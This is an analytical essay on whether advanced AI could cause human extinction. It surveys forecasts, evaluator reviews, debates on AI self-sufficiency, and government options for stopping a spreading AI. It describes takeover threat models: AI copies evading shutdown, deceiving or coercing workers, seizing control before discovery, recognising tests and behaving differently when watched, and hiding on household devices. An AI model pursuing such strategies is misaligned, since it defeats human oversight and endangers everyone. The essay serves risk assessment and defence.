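In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. They do not think the case depends on a particular weapon, and argue that people should expect to lose to a superintelligence even if they can't say how. They compare this to a beginner playing chess against the best computer program. The beginner can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well, but can still predict that the program will win.

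A serious objection to RAND's method is that a study of known threats will tend to underestimate the risk. An AI that did decades of research in a short time might discover dangers that nobody has identified. In 1900, a careful list of weapons that could destroy a city would not have included the atomic bomb, and scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria only in December 2024.

But the chess example assumes much of what it is meant to prove. In chess, both players start with equal pieces, see the whole board and know all the rules. A strong program can still lose to an average player if it starts with too few pieces, and a new AI might begin with no factories or territory, while people control its electricity. It would also have to learn things nobody has discovered. Some of these discoveries would require experiments, which take time and equipment and might attract attention.

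The main dispute is perhaps over how much a superintelligence could work out by thinking alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to need few experiments and to find methods of killing people that no one would think to guard against. Their critics expect physical work to slow it down and expose it. Evidence from existing AI systems can't settle the dispute, because none of them is a superintelligence. The possibility of unknown methods is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it doesn't justify near-certainty of extinction, because it would be just as hard to rule out if no such method existed.

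### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He imagined an AI with roughly the abilities of a skilled person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

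An invented example shows how the numbers work. Suppose that training takes 10^30 calculations and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so running one copy for a year takes about 3.15 × 10^21 calculations. The number of copies that the training computers could run for a year is then

10^30 ÷ (3.15 × 10^21) ≈ 320 million

Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million copies of the AI, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He argued that if billions of them worked together against people, civilisation would be in trouble even if none was cleverer than a talented human.

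He considered the obvious objections. Copies of a program have no bodies, but they could use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to act for them, and they could operate robots. People could switch off the computers, so the AIs would need places safe from shutdown, perhaps property that human allies had bought in their own names. Rival companies would have their own AIs, but these would not help if all the AIs sided with each other. There would probably be warning signs, but revolutions have those too and can still move very quickly from scattered incidents to open fighting.

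The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. Since 2022, developers have increasingly improved their systems' answers by letting them calculate for longer. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as in the example, there would be 3.2 million copies instead of 320 million. That is still more than the number of people in any army, but far fewer than the number of people in the world.

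Coordination is a bigger uncertainty. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can work together on an attack. But they all came from one company, so their success does not show that systems from competing companies would join forces against people. Karnofsky assumed that they would, to explore what would follow. Copies of the same model might cooperate more easily because they would share goals, but they would also share weaknesses that defenders could exploit.

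He also defined defeat broadly, as an outcome in which AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument makes it more plausible that AIs could take over without genius-level intelligence, but they would still cause human extinction only if they had a reason to kill people or were completely indifferent to them.

### What forecasters think

None of these arguments gives a probability. The most careful attempt to collect estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, and 80 experts, mostly on particular threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and explained their reasoning to each other, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

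The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100, with "experts" meaning specialists in the threat concerned:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
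| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, mostly because they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to happen at all. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely it thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For AI, this is 18 per cent for the superforecasters and 25 per cent for the experts. For nuclear weapons, it is about 2 and 7 per cent. Both groups therefore expected an AI catastrophe to be much harder to survive than a nuclear one, which fits the idea that a hostile AI, unlike an accident or a war, would keep acting against the survivors.

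Eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In 2023 the same institute tried again with two groups, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They all read each other's arguments, questioned experts and looked for events that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

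The institute looked for a development before 2030 that would narrow the gap between the groups. The best candidate was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that learning the result of such tests would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. When asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including a severe drop in human well-being, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30 per cent and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics expected AI to develop slowly enough for institutions to respond, and they thought that extraordinary claims needed stronger evidence. The worried group thought it would be strange to assume that people would be safe after creating something more intelligent than themselves.

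In September 2025 the institute checked the tournament's shorter-term predictions. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

This undermines one of the sceptics' reasons, that progress would be slow, and anyone whose low estimate rested on that reason should probably raise it. It affects their other reasons less, because a sceptic who was wrong about how soon AI becomes capable could still be right about how well societies will cope.

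Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures, which depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median estimate was 5 per cent among those asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10 per cent among those asked a narrower question about the same outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the estimates can't be very precise.

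### Warnings from insiders in 2026

By late 2026, some people who worked closely with the most advanced systems were giving much higher estimates for the nearer future. In September, after a colleague at Anthropic had resigned over similar concerns, the researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He was referring to the next ten years and a future without proper safeguards, and considered the current risk low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026).

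In Toronto, Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the American military. A week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if companies raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the three-year risk near 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

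These figures follow from how soon Christiano expects superintelligence. In his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said there was a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. One reason was that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI.

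It is easy to read all these numbers as answers to the same question, but they differ in both the outcome and the period:

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on AI (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group (2023) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
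| Worried group (2023) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills everyone, without proper safeguards | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano (2026) | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano (2026) | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |

The forecasts cover different periods, which makes the disagreement larger than it looks. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance of extinction in ten years would be about 1 per cent a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 would be about 0.005 per cent a year, some 200 times lower. Part of the difference may reflect how much AI improved between 2022 and 2026. The people who speak out are also not a random sample, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone is more likely to work on preventing it and to make the news by talking about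 it.

Other well-known estimates vary just as much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and about 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

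Hinton's description seems right. Forecasters earn trust by predicting similar events many times and checking the results, and nobody can do that for extinction. Vermeer also doubted that the available forecasts, which he said often ranged from 0 to 10 per cent by 2100, were much use to policymakers. The forecasts show that many informed people take the danger seriously and that discussion alone does not bring them to agree, but not whether the true risk is 1 or 20 per cent.

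### Low risk, for now

Whether today's AI systems could cause a catastrophe is a narrower question, and testers have more evidence on it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low in July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models still had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to give the models good goals.

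The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. One difficulty is that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano also warned in Toronto. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

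The assessments became slightly less reassuring during 2026. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. A commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that by August Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

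Limited ability is a protection, but it weakens every time a company releases a more capable model, as companies have since July. It could weaken faster if AI speeds up AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in this area too, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

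## How long would an AI depend on people to keep it running?

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon stop running, because it could not yet meet RAND's requirement that it operate without people. This dependence gives people some protection while it lasts.

This protection would end once AI became self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would consist of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and robots to build and maintain everything.

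An AI would need more than ability to meet this definition. It might know how to run a power station but have no robots installed to do it. Lasting a few years on solar panels and stored parts would not be enough either. Cotra notes that better software could fit more copies onto the same chips for a while, but the AIs would eventually have to make more chips.

### From the power station to the mine

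People still work at every stage of the supply chain behind AI:

| Stage | What people still do in 2026 | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run control rooms, deliver fuel, repair lines | Widespread blackouts, probably within days |
| Cooling | Service pumps and chillers | Chips would overheat and shut down soon after a breakdown |
| Spare parts | Replace failed chips, cables and power supplies | Computing power would shrink over several years |
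| Chip making | Adjust and repair machines, solve unexpected faults | No new chips |
| Mining and materials | Run mines, refineries and transport | Factories would use up their stocks |

Electricity is the most urgent need. Data centres usually have batteries for a few minutes and diesel for a day or two. Some solar, wind and hydroelectric plants could run for much longer without staff, but if the grid shut down, someone would have to restart it.

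The chips that run an AI wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and roughly half the faults were in the chips or their memory. If each of those chip and memory faults had ruined a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year, and about 40 per cent would still work after ten years without replacements. An AI with its own electricity and a store of spare parts might therefore last for years.

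Making new chips is much harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Those suppliers need metals, chemicals and very pure quartz, and the mines and refineries that provide these materials need spare parts too.

Some stages of production already run almost without people. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where robots have assembled other robots since 2001, though it still needs parts and electricity from outside. Cotra points out in a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major industry would still cut its output to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, have made farming far more productive, but they still need farmers to run them.

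### Why it might take less than ten years

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist by early 2031 and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036. She accepts that AI is far from this today. In January 2026, AI agents still could not run a vending machine at a profit, and they were worse than people at learning on the job and remembering things over long projects.

She expects AI research to close these gaps. In her later post, she thought that within a couple of years AI would be able to make at least slow progress in AI research without people, if it could not already. About two years after that, she thought, AI would matter more to the research than people did. The resulting systems might learn new skills from far less data than today's, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. The remaining task would be to build and install enough machines.

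Cotra expects this to happen quickly because it would be profitable. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and they could buy or build any part of the supply chain that moved too slowly. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. This is probably the weakest step in her argument, because the supply chain includes mines, power lines and chemical plants, which are slower to build and more heavily regulated than software.

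### Are robots' brains or bodies the problem?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra defended her forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would never become self-sufficient.

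Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is not good enough, which AI progress could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Human bodies also work for decades and heal themselves, while a robot may need a new motor after a week.

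Remote-controlled machines support Cotra's view. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through robots. Such hardware can therefore do skilled work when a person controls it. But these machines are expensive and technicians maintain them, so they are not evidence against Lee's point about durability and repairs.

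The number of replacement robots an AI would need depends heavily on how long each robot lasts. Suppose it needed 10 million working robots. If each lasted ten years, factories would have to make a million a year to replace the ones that wore out. If each lasted a year, they would have to make 10 million a year, and if each lasted a week, 520 million, which is more than five times the number of cars and trucks the world makes in a year.

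### Robots at work in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a low base. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. They shipped about 18,500 in all of 2025. If production doubled every year from the 2025 level, it would reach about 590,000 in 2030 and 9.5 million in 2034.

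It is less clear how many of these robots do useful work. IDC estimated that about 30 per cent of the shipments in early 2026 went into real-world work, and the rest to places such as laboratories, schools and exhibitions. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a smaller total of 19,100 shipments, with more than 70 per cent going to industrial and commercial uses. The two counts may be based on different definitions of work, since a robot that entertains shoppers has a commercial use but may not count as doing real-world work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimated that only a few thousand of the 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. Buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment.

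The humanoid robots already in use do narrow jobs. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months before their maker retired them. The research company Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028. Tesla has started building its Optimus robot on a production line, and Elon Musk said production would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. That would be about a million a year, more than IDC expects from the whole industry in 2030. Musk's timetables have often been too optimistic, however.

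Ordinary factory robots are far more common. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025 to a record 5 million. At that rate it would double about every eight years. Most are fixed in place and repeat a few movements, and people bring them parts and repair them.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

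Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that aren't in any manual, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge before then, because automating the work would be profitable. She also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

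Training seems more promising than trial and error, which is slow in a chip factory. A wafer, the thin disc of silicon that becomes a batch of chips, typically spends around three months in production, so an AI might wait that long to learn whether a change had worked. An AI that had watched skilled people work for years would be much better off. Lee's argument is therefore strongest against an AI that suddenly lost its human workers, and weaker against one that had been advising them all along.

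### Who would pay to automate the last 1 per cent?

Lee also doubted that companies would have much reason to remove the last workers. A simple robot that does 90 per cent of a task is often cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid that can do all of it, and a person can do the remaining 10 per cent. He expected companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and then expand production while keeping people for the rest.

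Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that chip factories would be an exception. Demand for AI chips is very high, and attempts to build more factories in the United States have run into a shortage of trained workers. Cotra agreed that AI companies would press for automation because TSMC was not expanding fast enough for them. Lee accepted that more factories would be very profitable, but he was not sure robots would help, since factories had probably already automated most routine work.

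Collier objected to Cotra that chip making depends on thousands of other products whose makers have less to gain from automation. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn many kinds of physical work at once, much as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program computers through the same broad training. If she is wrong, a few jobs in obscure industries that are unprofitable to automate could keep AI dependent on people long after it had automated the most valuable work.

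### Routes that need few robots

An AI might not need many robots if it had people to do the physical work. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI directing workers who wore cameras and earpieces and needed no expertise. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hoped people would not put up with it. Cotra thought millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers, but Lee thought they would need at least millions, because people would have to be on hand at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space where a machine gets stuck.

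Cotra also suggested that a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and direct laboratory research that led to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee did not rule this out, but thought it might take decades. He compared the human body to a bird. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. A breakthrough of this kind would not show up beforehand in robot production figures, so it is hard to be confident that its probability is low.

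### What each would watch for

Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easily people could repair them. He said a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments in 2026 fit that description better than he might have expected, but robots in showrooms are weak evidence that robots can replace workers.

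Cotra would also track how good robot hands are and how fast general-purpose robot software is improving. If the software stopped improving for a couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer. She would count specialised machines as progress too, but Lee would see many specialised robots and few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential.

Above all, Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She also wants to know how quickly that number is falling, because an AI that needed only a few hundred people could rely on a small group it had coerced or won over.

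### An industrial explosion

Some researchers think that once robots could do most physical work, industry would grow so fast that any remaining dependence on people would not last long. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this rapid growth an industrial explosion. Today a second factory needs a second set of workers, so the shortage of workers limits growth. If robots could build factories, power stations and more robots, industry could keep doubling, perhaps every few years or even every few months.

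The arithmetic is simple. Let *y* be the value of what machines produce in a year, as a share of their own value. If *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines and *d* is the share of machines that wears out, the stock of machines grows each year by

*g* = *s* × *y* − *d*

Suppose *y* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1. If a fifth of output goes into new machines, the stock grows by 6 per cent a year and doubles in about 12 years. If all output does, the stock grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether new machines need new workers, since there is little point in making more machines today without people to run them.

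Damon Binder, who studies risks from AI and biology at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate. He used official American tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He calculated from these that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Assuming robots and chips cost ten times as much hardly changed the result. Mineral shortages would not stop the growth, although oil would run short.

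The start would be slower because few of the necessary machines exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the think tank Forethought also expect people to do much of the early work. They describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers, then a second in which machines reproduce themselves, and discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

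Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, but he assumes the hardest part, which is an AI that can do any work a person can do remotely. He acknowledges that current systems are not close to this. The tables also measure industries' purchases in dollars, but even a very cheap part can stop a factory if nobody can supply it.

In one of his replies to critics, he argues that an economy could grow fast without being self-sufficient. If people still had to do one task in 20, for example, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because people could move to that task from all the others. But if those people died, output could still fall to zero. So an AI could control an enormous industrial economy and still depend completely on the people who did the last few jobs.

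### Does dependence protect people?

For now, dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that an AI with long-term goals would try to kill everyone. Such an AI would also have a reason to prevent nuclear war and keep the power grid running. But it might not need to protect everybody. Even 80 million workers would be only about 1 per cent of the world's population. They would need farmers, doctors and many others to support them, but the AI could still let most countries collapse if the regions it relied on kept working.

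An AI that still needed people could behave well and wait for companies to build robots that could do their work. Waiting would be risky, because its developers might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. If the chance of either happening were 10 per cent each year, the AI would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A high risk of discovery might push an AI to seize control before it could do without people.

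Cotra thinks an AI could take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. The simplest approach would be to pay them. Power station workers already do their jobs for wages without knowing who uses the electricity, and most of them might carry on after a takeover. An AI could also deceive people into building what it needed by presenting a robot factory as an ordinary business.

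Coercing people on a large scale would be harder, but dictatorships have done it. In 1944 more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Nazi Germany's economy, most of them forced to. But the regime had soldiers, police and a large population that mostly cooperated. An AI without robot guards would need human enforcers and would have to keep them loyal.

Workers who understood the situation could refuse to cooperate, and governments could try cutting power to data centres. But hospitals and homes use the same grid, so stopping work would also hurt the workers themselves. They would have to act together, while the AI could reward those who stayed at work. The AI's dependence on people would give them some bargaining power after a takeover, but less as robots replaced them. This dependence is therefore much stronger evidence against extinction in the next few years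 than against a takeover.

Even the protection against extinction is incomplete, because an AI could misjudge how much it needed people. If Lee is right that much essential knowledge is unwritten, an AI that relied on written records would tend to underestimate how many workers it needed. It could not safely test its estimate by doing without them all. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few people left in the supply chain are replaceable. An AI that guessed wrong might kill everyone and then break down a year later.

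An AI might also have no reason to preserve itself. If a malicious person built a system to cause as much damage as possible, it might need to work only once, so the threat of losing its electricity would not deter it. That threat would also do little to deter an AI that expected its developers to switch it off the next day.

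## Could governments stop an AI that had spread around the world?

While AI still depends on people to run its power stations and data centres, governments could in principle stop it by switching those off. This would be fairly easy if the AI ran in one building. It would be much harder if the AI had copied itself to computers in many countries, because governments would have to find the copies, and shutting down the networks and electricity they use might also cut off hospitals, banks and waterworks.

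Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, considered three last resorts for the United States in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent to fight the hostile one. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world or soon would, and that officials had established that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose these options because each might have a global effect and the United States might be able to carry it out alone at short notice.

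### Nuclear explosions in space

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its radiation strikes the air below and creates a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The pulse causes a sudden high voltage in anything that acts as an antenna, such as a cable or power line, and this can destroy connected electronics. Governments would use the pulse to try to destroy the computers that the AI runs on, or the power and communications equipment those computers need.

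At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. An antenna a centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut that to about 50 volts, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse put out some street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the electricity supply there kept working.

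Each explosion would produce a pulse of at least three-quarters of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States is roughly 8 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 80 explosions, which fits Vermeer's rough estimate of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

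Vermeer argues that such an attack would make sense only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that the AI depended on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

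He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to cover the whole world. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to modern equipment without setting one off. The buildings around large data centres may shield them fairly well. Power grids are more exposed because long lines collect more energy, so the attack might work mainly by causing blackouts, which would also stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries. If the AI survived in shielded robots or restored itself from backups, people would have destroyed the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

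The danger of retaliation is just as serious. To Russia or China, dozens of American nuclear missiles would look like the start of a war. Russian officers may have feared this kind of electromagnetic pulse attack during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. The United States could try to explain its intentions first, but the AI might have compromised the communications it used, and Russian or Chinese leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to believe the explanation.

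### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and to keep existing copies from working together. Nobody has a single switch for this, because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail.

The companies that run the largest networks could try to cut the AI off by no longer carrying traffic. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based outside the US. Even then, a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

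Governments could also try to switch off the domain name system, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier option. But many other computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. The system also exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so an AI could store the numbers and do without it.

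Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but Vermeer thinks nobody could finish in time. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect. Thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites around the world. Disabling the busiest connections would slow traffic considerably, but satellites and private links would still carry some of it.

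All these approaches would do great harm, because payments, emergency services, traffic control and much industrial machinery depend on the internet. The harm would grow each day. Even a complete shutdown would leave the AI running on every computer it had already reached. People would have to remove it by other means, and organise that work without the internet.

### Sending another AI after it

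Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could fight a hostile one. The first, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto the same computers as the hostile AI and leave it less computing power. They would also slow down computers that people needed. Designers could include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the hostile AI might find the switch and use it first.

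The second kind would hunt for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. It would have an important advantage, because governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the hostile AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. But it might need as much independence as its opponent to win, and people could then lose control of it as well.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they remain speculative. One of his requirements for both tools, advanced hacking skills, looks much easier to meet than it did in 2025. By late 2026, the strongest models that AISI tested could break into a hardened simulated network without human help. But no security team was defending that network, and the tests did not show that such a model could beat an active opponent or stay under control while fighting one.

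A government could combine all three options, using the AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the nuclear pulse only if both failed. Vermeer concludes that existing tools, even combined, are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, so preventing this situation is extremely important.

### Cutting the power and working with other countries

Vermeer's conclusion depends partly on what he chose to study. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or splitting networks into separate parts. He also left out anything that required long negotiations with other countries, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. But he wrote that these measures would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy, and that cutting the power would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where officials could identify specific targets.

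Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, has since written a wider plan that covers many of these measures. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he argues that a response should target what an AI needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He sorts the possible measures into three classes by how much disruption they would cause.

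| Class | Main measures against a hostile AI | Harm from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating a system or a single data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage and possible failure of supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and production over wide areas | Catastrophic, with billions of people likely to lose reliable food, water or medical care |

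Officials would start with the mildest measure that might work and keep it in place until they were sure the threat had gone. Gruetzemacher instead recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. These would work like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. The halted systems can restart quickly once the cause is clear, but a quick restart would be a mistake against an opponent that was waiting for it.

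Governments' chances of stopping a spreading AI would depend heavily on speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile AI starts in one data centre and doubles the number it occupies every day. After two days it is in 4, and cutting their power would be a local problem. After ten days it is in 1,024. If governments then shut down 99 per cent of those, about 10 remain, and the AI could be back in more than 1,000 within a week.

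For this reason, Gruetzemacher insists that people remove the AI before they restore services. He warns that it could hide pieces of itself on household devices and reassemble them once the networks came back, though he accepts that a system scattered like this might run very slowly. The most reliable remedy would be to replace the computers and network equipment, or to leave some of the equipment off indefinitely, but he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

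Officials would also have to decide whether a shutdown was worth its cost. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is as dangerous as they fear, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* the number of deaths if nothing does, and *C* the number of deaths that the shutdown would cause. If deaths were all that mattered, a shutdown would be worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a hostile AI would kill a billion people and a shutdown has an even chance of stopping it. A shutdown that killed 10 million people would be worthwhile if the probability that the AI was hostile was above 2 per cent. If the shutdown killed 200 million, that probability would have to be above 40 per cent. Waiting for better evidence would make officials more certain, but it would also give the AI time to spread, which would make a shutdown less likely to work.

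Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders the most drastic measures, which is stricter than the formula. His caution seems right, because nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a much smaller one during a crisis, and a government that acted on every such suspicion could cause several disasters by responding to false alarms. But he acknowledges that officials may not be able to reach high confidence quickly. By the time the evidence was good enough, a shutdown might no longer work.

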